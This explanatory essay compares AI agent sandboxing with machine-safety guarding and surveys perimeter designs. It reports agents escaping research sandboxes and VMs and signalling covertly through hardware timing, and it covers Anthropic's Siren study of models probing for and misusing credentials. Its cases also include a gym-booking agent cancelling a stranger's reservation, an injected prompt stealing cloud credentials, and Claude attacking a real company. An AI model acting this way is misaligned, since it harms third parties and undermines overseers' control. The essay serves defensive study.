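Anthropic didn't expect such judgement from the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave them a boundary that doesn't require it. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine on the desktop, where only a settings folder and the user's chosen folder are visible. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. But the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop out to let Claude still respond and help find the fault.

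It also moved the local connectors, programs that link the agent to other software on the same computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when an update left them incompatible with the virtual machine, and some needed to reach databases on the host. According to Anthropic, moving the loop weakened security only a little, because the agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine. Moving the connectors seems to have weakened it more, because they now run like any other program the user installs. The virtual machine doesn't confine them, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

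A virtual machine takes time to start, and Cowork's also caused a problem that Anthropic had overlooked. Many companies install security software that watches the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software could detect Cowork only as a single process, because the virtual machine's isolation prevented it from monitoring what happened inside. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring. The wire fence around a robot doesn't have this drawback, since a supervisor can see through it.

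### One task, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to install a package, run a project's tests and upload the results. The agent works in a container without general network access. Something has to cross the container's boundary at almost every stage, not just during the upload.

1. The project goes in. A mount or a copy brings the files into the container, along with any text in them that an attacker wrote. If the model runs on the provider's servers, whatever the agent reads also goes out to those servers, and commands come back.
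2. The package goes in. The agent starts a package manager, a program that downloads published code, but the container blocks a direct connection to the public registry. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that the container of ChatGPT, the chat service of the AI company OpenAI, solves this with internal proxies. They fetch packages for the package managers, while other code in the container has no general access to the internet. Engineers can fix the version of a package, verify its signature and review its source. Anthropic warns that these checks address dangerous code but miss prompt injection, such as instructions in the package's documentation.
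3. The tests run. If they need nothing from outside, they can stay in the container, where the kernel checks each file they open and each program they start. A test that queries a remote database needs another entry on the allowlist. The output then goes to the model as text, and a package from a stranger may have written part of it.
4. The results go out. The upload needs a permitted destination and a credential, which a gateway can add to the request so that the agent never holds it. The gateway can check the address, the account and the size of the file. It has no reliable way to establish that the file contains test results and nothing else. If a remote service handles the upload, its owner can also change how it behaves after the user has approved it.

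A robot cell also has openings, but engineers know the size of a pallet and can make the opening fit. They can't do the same for a software package coming in or a results file going out, because neither has a fixed shape. Whether the code is safe and the file harmless depends on their contents, but the layers around the agent mostly check origin, destination and permission.

The package proxy is a separate risk because the agent can reach it from inside the sandbox and the proxy can reach the internet. When many agents use the same proxy, it is also the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to avoid.

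### OpenAI's rebuilt research sandboxes

OpenAI had a service of this kind in the sandboxes where it trains and tests its models. Containers got their software from an internal package mirror, a local stand-in for the public registries, and some could read the web through a controlled cache. Many containers shared a credential for the mirror. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet through flaws in this service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

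In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how it is rebuilding its containment. It is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even through another service, though they may use a cache where a task requires it. Independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to keep a workload from altering its own network boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying problem in 1975, when they wrote that to learn whether someone can read a file, one must also check whether that person can change the file's permissions.

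OpenAI also requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the cluster each have a separate layer of network isolation, so agents should still be contained if one layer fails. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test the research environment regularly, including combinations of services, which tests of single components would miss.

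On 20 September a model in training nevertheless gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates web addresses into network addresses. OpenAI paused its frontier training. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the company blocked the route at two independent layers and restricted DNS requests to approved domains and record types. Training resumed on 1 October.

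On 23 October, OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models now train without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models still have browsers and coding tools, but use them in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

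OpenAI's clusters still have some outside connections, which the company kept for metrics, logging and authentication. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who said that complete separation would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and who doubted that the added security would justify the cost.

OpenAI tested the new boundaries by having teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, and it gave them code and configuration details. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and that each weakness gave limited internet access. Some agents escaped from virtual machines, and others passed messages between isolated machines through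 the timing of the hardware. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company has patched many of the flaws, but Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

These results weaken one of Anthropic's conclusions from May. Its engineers had found that standard components such as hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held, while the software they wrote themselves failed. By October OpenAI was contributing security fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Years of resistance to human attackers are still a good reason to choose a component, but they are weaker evidence of how well it will withstand teams of agents that can search for flaws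 at this scale.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company's strongest models continuously attack its own containment, and concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI depends most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave. As a model gains access in deployment, the company relies more on the model's training and on other controls. A customer's agent often has to use live websites and real accounts, so OpenAI cannot keep it in the offline training environment.

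## Does an AI agent have a hazard zone?

A fence protects people because a robot arm has a fixed reach, injures only people who come near it, doesn't search for gaps and is mostly harmless once it stops. Engineers can also estimate how often the safeguards will fail, because their parts wear out at roughly known rates. None of these conditions fully holds for an agent that works with live websites and real accounts. Such an agent still has a hazard zone, but its edge is harder to find and easier to move.

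### Reach without geometry

An engineer finds a robot's reach by measuring the arm, the tool and the load. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a graph with a dot for each system and an arrow from each system to any other it can act on.

Suppose a coding agent's sandbox permits direct access only to a test database and a package service that supplies published code. Three other systems are off limits: a public code-hosting site, another company's build server that downloads and runs code from that site, and the customer database that the build server updates. A count of what the agent can reach starts with the systems it can access directly from the sandbox, then adds any that can be reached from those, and continues until a round adds nothing new.

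At first the agent can reach two systems. Then someone gives the package service access to the internet, and the service forwards whatever the sandbox sends. This adds one arrow, from the package service to the code-hosting site.

| System | Can act on | Steps from the sandbox, before | Steps from the sandbox, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | nothing before, the code-hosting site after | 1 | 1 |
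| Test database | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Code-hosting site | build server | out of reach | 2 |
| Build server | customer database | out of reach | 3 |
| Customer database | nothing | out of reach | 4 |

The agent can now reach five systems. The sandbox's own allowlist still has two entries, so an administrator who checks only that list will find no change. OpenAI's research sandboxes had a route like this before the Hugging Face breach.

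The arrow points from the code-hosting site to the build server because code from the site runs on the server, even though the server opens the connection. Someone who drew the graph from a log of network connections would draw that arrow backwards and miss two of the five systems.

An agent can also add arrows by finding credentials. If the other company stops its build server from running unreviewed code, the arrow from the hosting site disappears and the agent can reach only three systems. But if someone has left a key to the customer database in the test database, and the customer database accepts logins from the internet, the agent can reach a fourth system as soon as it reads the key. A key is useful only if the agent has a route to the system it unlocks, so the same key would have added nothing in the original sandbox, which had no access to the internet.

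The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview searched their environment for credentials and in several cases recovered them (CoSAI, 2026).

The count can be too high, because an arrow means only that one system can affect another in some way. For example, the agent may be able to upload a file to the hosting site but not to make the build server choose it. The count can also be too low, because the drawing has no arrows for undiscovered flaws.

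### Harm without contact

Distance protects people from a robot, but an agent can harm someone far away by changing a record that matters to them. This happened on a small scale in Australia in August 2026.

A man the press calls Andrew asked an agent called OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to Willison (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Within minutes, according to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent told Andrew that it had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym meant to allow. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months rather than weeks.

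Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place. It tried this on the first person on the list, and it worked. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it reported. Andrew asked it to undo the change, but according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent replied that it could not add the person back.

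The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains the flaw. The gym's software checked that a customer could make a reservation and join a waiting list, but not that the booking they cancelled was their own.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, notes that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. It treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew's request made this more likely because nobody can move up a waiting list unless somebody else leaves it or moves down. A receptionist would probably have pointed that out and refused. The stranger lost only a place in a queue for a fitness class, but the same missing check in a hospital's software could cause a patient to miss an operation.

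The agent used access Andrew had given it to send requests to a service he wanted it to use, so it didn't escape from anything. A sandbox that blocked the gym's website would have prevented the cancellation, but also the booking. The graph doesn't show the problem either, because the arrow from the agent to the booking system was always there and the number of reachable systems never changed.

### Reach and authority

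CoSAI uses the gym case to distinguish access to a resource from authority to act on it. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach the booking system, while authority determines what the agent may do there. The gym agent's permissions specified which functions it could call, but not whose reservations it could use them on.

CoSAI wants each permission to specify the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the action, the resource and a condition. A permission for Andrew's agent might read, "On Andrew's behalf, cancel a reservation in Andrew's name before the class begins." If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent must have no more authority than the first. An assistant that only compares timetables would not be able to cancel anything.

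Adding this information to the graph makes it much more accurate but also much larger. If the gym has 5,000 reservations, the single arrow to the booking system represents 5,000 possible cancellations, of which Andrew is entitled to make perhaps three. Andrew also cannot reliably enforce that limit, because the record of who owns each reservation is on the gym's server. A factory that buys a robot can build the fence itself, but an agent's owner often depends on other people to have built proper access controls.

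Norm Hardy described an earlier version of this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics about its own use and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output replaced the billing records.

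The compiler had the company's permission to write statistics and the customer's request to write output, but the system had no way to connect each write with the right permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and nobody could supply one for the billing records without first receiving it.

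The gym's server is a confused deputy, like the compiler. It has power over every reservation, and it used that power for a customer who was entitled to change only his own. An agent can also be a confused deputy, when a prompt injection gets it to use its owner's credentials for an attacker. At the gym, however, no attacker was involved, and the agent found by itself that the check was missing.

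### Looking for a way out

Unlike a welding robot, which keeps welding if there is a hole in its fence, an AI agent may use a hole in its sandbox. Anthropic has measured how often its models do this when the hole is easy to find.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something that would help finish the task just outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the design. The researchers built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes, which ranged from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox contained a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability. The tasks were ordinary system administration, and the models could not complete some of them without leaving the sandbox. The bait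 was an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service.

Some instructions told the model to search thoroughly or stressed the job's urgency, but none permitted it to leave its sandbox. A model that left entered a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains.

Four recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of the scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6%, where misuse means a use that no reasonable reading of the task would permit. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5, did so in 12.7% and 25.8% respectively. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent read a credential outside the sandbox, concluded that the task allowed it to use the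 credential, and ran a command with it, which added a new arrow to the graph.

Anthropic warns that these percentages do not estimate behaviour in real use, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting and the researchers switched off its products' safeguards. The newer models' results may also be too good. In their reasoning, the four recent models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, against 29 and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers can't tell whether suspicion made the models more careful or training made them both more suspicious and more careful. Training that discourages crossing boundaries accounts for some of the improvement, but Anthropic says it doesn't fully explain the result for Claude Mythos 5.2.

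Unlike a robot's reach, an agent's behaviour can change when it is told about the barrier around it. In the study, describing the sandbox in the model's instructions and adding six rules reduced attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96%. Under one rule, the model had to stop and report if it lacked access it needed. The recent models then reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, though Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced attempts, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

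But the holes in the sandbox were still open, and the remaining 2% matters more as an agent does more tasks. At that rate, an agent that faced ten thousand equally tempting situations would reach outside the sandbox about two hundred times.

### Failures that repeat

Performance levels for safety devices express failure as a probability per hour. This number is useful because hours of operation are much alike, and a worn relay is no more likely to fail when somebody reaches into the machine than at any other time.

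By contrast, a configuration error in a sandbox is present in every run, and whatever gets through once can usually get through again. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The researcher repeated the prompt 25 times, and it worked 24 times. Claude had no reason to suspect the instructions, because its user had supplied them.

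Different models can also find the same flaw. CoSAI cites a test of nine models against one hardened sandbox, in which models independently discovered a weakness that the underlying software's documentation had warned about for years. Shared flaws reduce the benefit of adding layers. Two barriers that each fail once in a thousand attempts will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. If both contain the same flaw, an agent that gets through the first will also get through the second.

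The danger also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. Anthropic reports that prompt injections in one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier results. The single-attempt figure alone therefore understates the danger from a persistent attacker by a factor of at least fifty.

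Anthropic's incidents are another example of why an average can mislead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises. That is one incident for about every 47,000 runs, but the risk was not spread evenly. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left internet access open, although the models had been told they had none. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real domain, and Claude attacked the real company in four separate runs. Repeating that exercise under the same conditions would probably have produced the same attack.

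Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the gym agent was doing an ordinary task, although it ran an older model and did much less damage.

Machine safety also has repeatable failures. A programming error in a safety controller is always present, and a worker who tapes down a gate switch does it on purpose. Engineers handle these failures through design rules, testing and inspection, because failure rates for worn parts don't account for them. In sandboxing, repeatable failures make up most of the problem.

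### Harm after the agent has stopped

Stopping a robot removes most of the danger, provided it doesn't drop its load, but stopping an agent only prevents further actions and does not undo earlier ones. The agent had already finished when Andrew objected to the cancellation, and switching it off would not have given the stranger the place back. Being able to stop an agent quickly therefore doesn't mean that stopping it will help.

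Harm can even begin after the agent has stopped. A coding agent writes code that has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Suppose an agent writes a billing program in March 2027 and gets the rule for leap years wrong. The program passes its tests, a developer approves it, and the operator deletes the sandbox the same afternoon. The error first affects a customer on 29 February 2028, even though the sandbox had no direct connection to that customer's bill and every barrier worked as intended.

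An agent can also cause harm through advice, without any access to the machine. If it gives a mechanic the wrong torque setting for a bolt and the mechanic uses it, the bolt may hold for months before it fails.

In the closest documented case, one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the package was available for an hour and ran on 15 real systems. On one of them, it stole credentials that gave access to other resources at the company. According to CoSAI, the 15 included a security firm's malware scanner that installed the package automatically. This is only a partial example because the package was an attack tool, not the product of an ordinary task. It does illustrate the difficulty with stopping an agent, since shutting it down would not have kept anyone from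 downloading the package once it was public.

Restarting an agent may not give it a clean start. A restarted robot runs the program its engineers loaded, but many agents keep notes, settings and unfinished work between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in any of these loads again each time the agent starts.

A factory's products can also cause harm after they leave it. A robot can make a weak weld that breaks on a motorway two years later. A fence around the robot can't prevent that, so carmakers rely on inspections and recalls. Code that leaves a sandbox needs its own inspection for the same reason. Unlike a car door, though, a program can act on other systems wherever someone installs it, with whatever permissions it receives there.

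### When the zone is small and known

Some agents have a hazard zone similar to a physical machine's. Suppose an agent runs in a container with no network access, credentials or connection to other software, and the operator deletes the workspace after every session, along with any instructions planted in its files. An engineer can describe this zone before work starts and expect it to stay the same until the end. Anthropic describes the blast radius of its temporary containers for claude.ai as minimal. The remaining risks are a possible flaw in the container and whatever the user takes away from the session.

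Physical machines don't always have a fixed hazard zone either. A robot on a mobile platform carries its hazard zone with it, and a grinding wheel that bursts can injure someone far outside the machine's reach. In both cases, though, physics sets a limit that an engineer can calculate. A platform with a top speed of 2 metres per second can travel no more than 120 metres in a minute. A fragment thrown at 20 metres per second will land within about 40 metres on level ground, and a strong enough panel will stop it sooner.

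An agent connected to the internet has no equivalent of a top speed. A request to a server on another continent takes a fraction of a second, and the response may contain the credentials for the next server. The only limits are those people impose on what the agent may send or what the receiving systems will accept.

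## Where could a perimeter around an AI agent be drawn?

People can limit a connected agent at several points between it and whatever it might damage.

Suppose a bottling plant uses an agent for maintenance. The agent reads sensor data from the filling line and finds that a pump is vibrating more than usual. It orders a new bearing, pays the supplier and slows the pump until the part arrives. The plant could put a boundary in any of six places, from the agent's computer to the pump.

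| Boundary | What lies inside | What must still pass | Who enforces it | Physical counterpart | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with no network | The agent and its files | Whatever people carry in and out | The plant | Fixed fence with a hatch | Live data and direct action |
| Network exit | The agent and everything in its sandbox | Traffic to permitted destinations | The plant's firewall or proxy | Conveyor opening in a fence | Any site nobody thought to permit |
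| Credentials | Whatever the agent's accounts may do | Requests made with those accounts | The services that accept them | Limiting device on a robot | Tasks that need wider rights |
| Gateway for consequential actions | The agent and its harmless actions | Payments, publications and deletions that satisfy the rules | The plant's gateway | Gate with guard locking | Delay, and rules to write and maintain |
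| Systems and people that guard themselves | Each thing that might be harmed | Requests its owner accepts | Each owner separately | Helmets and gloves | Work for every owner |
| Physical equipment | The pump and its safety controller | Commands within safe limits | The safety controller | Safety-rated speed limit | Stoppages, and changes made only on site |

The plant can build four of these boundaries itself. The boundaries at the credentials and the supplier's website depend on how carefully the supplier checks requests.

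### A computer with no network

If the agent's computer has no network connection, a technician has to copy the sensor data onto a drive and carry it over. The agent writes a diagnosis and a draft order. The technician carries these back, buys the bearing and slows the pump. The agent can't pay anyone or change a setting, and there is no list of permitted network destinations that someone could misconfigure.

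Isolating the agent removes most of what it offers the plant over a chatbot, because the data may be a day old and the technician still does the ordering. Isolation suits work that people can check before they use it, such as a mathematical proof or an analysis of old records.

Even this boundary has an opening, because the technician leaves with the draft order and acts on it. An agent trying to change something outside the boundary could do so through what it writes in the order.

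### The sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a room that an agent would have no reason to try to escape. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward, a number that represents how satisfied people are with its work. A capable enough agent could earn more by taking control of the reward than by doing the task, and it would then have a reason to stop people from interfering.

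BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator answers with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes and chooses each action only to maximise the reward for the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes the same room and door.

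Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator presses the button after step 60. The agent earns nothing for the last 40 steps, and its rewards for the first 60 are already fixed. Money or influence it gained outside would come too late to raise its score, and persuading the operator to leave early would usually lower that score.

The door resembles guard locking on a robot cell, but a locked gate stays shut until the dangerous movement ends, while opening BoMAI's door ends the reward and with it the agent's reason to act. The operator is also inside the barrier with the hazard, rather than outside it as with a robot cell, and the room protects everyone else.

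The argument so far depends on the agent understanding its situation correctly, but BoMAI must learn how the world works from experience. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into having the stored number changed after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has observed.

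Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. The starting probability of each model is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs three more cells starts a thousand times less probable, other things being equal. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks its changes.

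The paper calls a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Its safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes while the agent is learning.

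The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models the agent considers. To guarantee this, BoMAI needs such an enormous collection of models that no real computer could run it.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. As tentative support, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents tended to use larger networks for larger tasks. They present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.
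- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

For the last of these, they sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They think the operator would face much less danger than a coal miner or an astronaut, and that a nation or a large company could afford the system. A machine safety engineer would probably reject the explosives, since a guard is supposed to protect the person nearest the machine.

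The safety theorem covers the long run and doesn't say how many episodes the agent needs to become safe. For the early period, there is only an informal argument that the agent will learn what the door does long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and a convincing false answer earns as much reward as a true one.

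The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and his co-authors reply that the agent could act only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and can tell which actions would carry it out.

The maintenance agent could not work under these conditions, because it has to pay the supplier before it finishes its task. The proof also applies to an algorithm that maximises reward within one episode by definition, and nobody has shown that a trained language model does that. A developer could still borrow one feature by scoring an agent's work in training before any of it has an effect outside. The agent would then have fewer chances to learn that outside effects can improve its score.

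### Zones, conduits and one-way links

The plant can give the agent live data by connecting it to the network and filtering traffic at the exit. An allowlist containing the sensor database and the supplier's website would cover the whole job. The agent could not look up a data sheet on another manufacturer's site, but it could use every function of the supplier's site that its account allowed. If the AI model runs elsewhere, the connection to it must also stay open, and CoSAI treats even that as a possible way for data to leave. CoSAI recommends automatically checking before each session that the sandbox blocks what it should, much as a firm measures the stopping time of a press, but such a check misses any route that nobody thought to test.

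Factories had to draw perimeters in networks before they had AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) explains that operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, originally ran without outside connections, but that firms have since linked it to business networks and cloud services.

The IEC 62443 standards divide such a network into zones joined by conduits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes a zone as assets grouped on the basis of risk. ISA (2020), the International Society of Automation's edition of the part on risk assessment, defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones and share the same security requirements. Engineers following this part first decide which system they are assessing and divide it into zones and conduits. They then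 assess the risk of each, set a target security level for it and document the requirements.

Many plants draw their zones using the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels. Sensors and motors are at Level 0, their controllers at Level 1, the systems that supervise a production line at Level 2, site-wide systems at Level 3, and business systems at Levels 4 and 5. Stouffer and his co-authors recommend firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. If the maintenance agent runs at Level 4, it cannot contact the pump's controller directly. Its request for a lower speed has to pass through Levels 3 and 2 to reach the controller, and the plant can check it at each crossing.

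A firewall between zones does not stop an agent from moving between devices in the same zone. If all 60 devices in a plant share a zone, an agent that takes over one of them may be able to reach the other 59. With six zones of ten devices, it can reach nine others directly and needs a conduit to go further. Smaller zones mean more rules to write and maintain. Six zones need five conduits if they are connected in a chain, or fifteen if every zone communicates with every other.

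This works well in factories partly because the traffic is predictable. A pump controller sends the same few readings to the same database all day, so engineers can list the connections it needs and block the rest. An agent chooses its connections as it works, and much of its value comes from finding ways to do a task that nobody planned. Specifying its traffic more closely removes some of that value and makes it more like an ordinary program.

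Even with predictable traffic, the edge can be hard to find. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners abroad, gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is part of the edge but doesn't appear on any network diagram. There is also no formula for placing the edge, as there is for placing a light curtain. ISA begins its standard by warning that there is no simple recipe, because threats, weaknesses, consequences and tolerance for risk differ between plants.

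Industrial practice also has to be adapted because the danger from an agent comes from inside the perimeter. NCSC wants equipment networks to open all their connections from the inside, so that outsiders cannot start one. Visitors such as a supplier's engineer connect through an intermediate system that relays and monitors their traffic. This protects the equipment from intruders, but an agent in a sandbox is already on the side that may open connections. Stouffer et al. come closer to what a sandbox needs when they advise plants to consider making their rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic.

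The strictest conduit is a one-way link, such as the data diode described in *ISA's Building a Resilient World*. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow. If the plant installs one between the filling line and the agent, the agent receives live sensor data but cannot send commands to the pump.

If the same link pointed the other way, the agent could send commands but not receive sensor data, which would be useless for maintenance and far more dangerous. A diode between the internet and the agent could bring in information without letting any out. But the agent couldn't request a particular web page without sending data out, so someone would have to choose the pages in advance, much as OpenAI now does for training. Adding a second diode in the opposite direction would make the link two-way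 again, and so would a technician who reads the agent's advice and adjusts the pump.

### What the credentials allow

If the agent has a network exit, the plant can still limit what the agent may do at the destinations it reaches. The plant could give it read-only access to the sensor database and a supplier account with a spending limit of €500 a month. The agent cannot exceed that limit through that account, however many orders it places and whatever its reasons. Like a limiting device on a robot, the spending limit holds even when the program it constrains goes wrong.

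The calculation fails if the agent finds someone else's password, so how long a credential lasts matters as well as what it permits. CoSAI recommends issuing credentials for a single task and revoking them automatically when it ends, which limits how long a stolen one can be used.

Narrow credentials can make an agent more useful overall, because people will trust it with more work. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live records.

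However, the plant can set only the limits that a service offers. The supplier's website might let the plant cap monthly spending but not restrict an account to pump parts. Brooker observes that most authorisation systems cannot express some of the limits people want, and that their rules tend not to combine across tools.

### Brooker's box

A gateway like Brooker's can add the missing rules. The plant's gateway might allow payments only to three named suppliers and limit orders for the same part to one a week.

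Brooker argues for putting this control outside the agent to preserve the flexibility that makes agents useful. An ordinary automated workflow is cheap and predictable, but it fails when someone changes a data format or an exception comes up. An agent is flexible enough to work around such problems. According to Brooker, that flexibility also makes instructions and training insufficient for safety, though he values them for making agents succeed more often. Guaranteeing safety by restricting how the agent thinks would sacrifice some of its flexibility. A fixed set of rules outside the agent avoids this trade-off because it places exact limits on the agent's actions without restricting its reasoning.

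This is the strongest argument for a digital perimeter, and it resembles the reasoning behind a robot's mechanical stops. It is most convincing for payments, which usually pass through a few known interfaces and specify an amount and a recipient. Deletion is harder to control because an agent can also destroy a record by overwriting it with blanks, or by changing a setting so that another program discards it. A gateway that checks only commands labelled "delete" would miss both. Publication has the same problem, since uploading a file to a shared folder may or may not make it public.

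The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. Amazon's product converts policies described in ordinary language into formal rules, and it would enforce a wrongly converted rule as reliably as a correct one. Brooker is mainly concerned with what agents do rather than what they say, so the box doesn't address the case where a technician believes an agent's wrong diagnosis.

The gateway is useful only if the agent can't go around it, so the sandbox's walls must hold too. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says that containing an agent with a virtual machine won't work, and quotes a tester who found ordinary virtual machines inadequate against agents skilled at cyberattacks. A reader commenting on the post quotes a more hopeful result from the same test, in which the agent crashed a virtual machine built for security but did not escape from it, though the tester allowed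 that it might have with more time. The evidence favours small, specialised virtual machines over general-purpose ones, but doesn't establish that any of them is safe. An operator could run a dangerous agent on a separate physical computer, which removes the shared hardware but not the network exit.

Brooker is less convincing about the side effects of permitted tools. He notes that online services are generally designed with hostile customers in mind and strictly limit their access. The gym's booking software was not designed this way, and a box around the gym agent would have let the cancellation through unless the agent's owner had thought to write a rule against it.

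### Boundaries at every resource

The gym held the booking records, so it was in the best position to prevent the cancellation. This is the main argument for checking authority at every resource. CoSAI compares an agent's access, though not its intent, to that of an employee who already has access to a company's secrets and code. It wants the credential to include the limits on its holder's authority, so that a system can check them at every call.

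A related approach, zero trust, also places the decision close to the resource. Stouffer and colleagues write that conventional network security often gives users broad access once they are inside the perimeter, whereas zero trust keeps evaluating each request. The supplier's server might accept orders from the plant's account only for parts in the contract and delivery to the plant. This check works even if the agent arrives by a route nobody had mapped, which no boundary around the agent can be guaranteed to cover.

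Its weakness is that many owners have to get it right. Suppose an agent can reach 200 systems and each has a 99% chance of checking ownership correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 check correctly is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An agent that tries many systems will probably find at least one with a faulty check, although the damage it can do there may be small.

Machine safety practice ranks helmets and gloves last among protective measures for a similar reason. They work only if every worker wears them every time. A server at least applies its check consistently to every request, but people are less able to guard themselves. A supplier can call the plant about an odd order, but the stranger on the gym's waiting list received no request to refuse and couldn't inspect the software.

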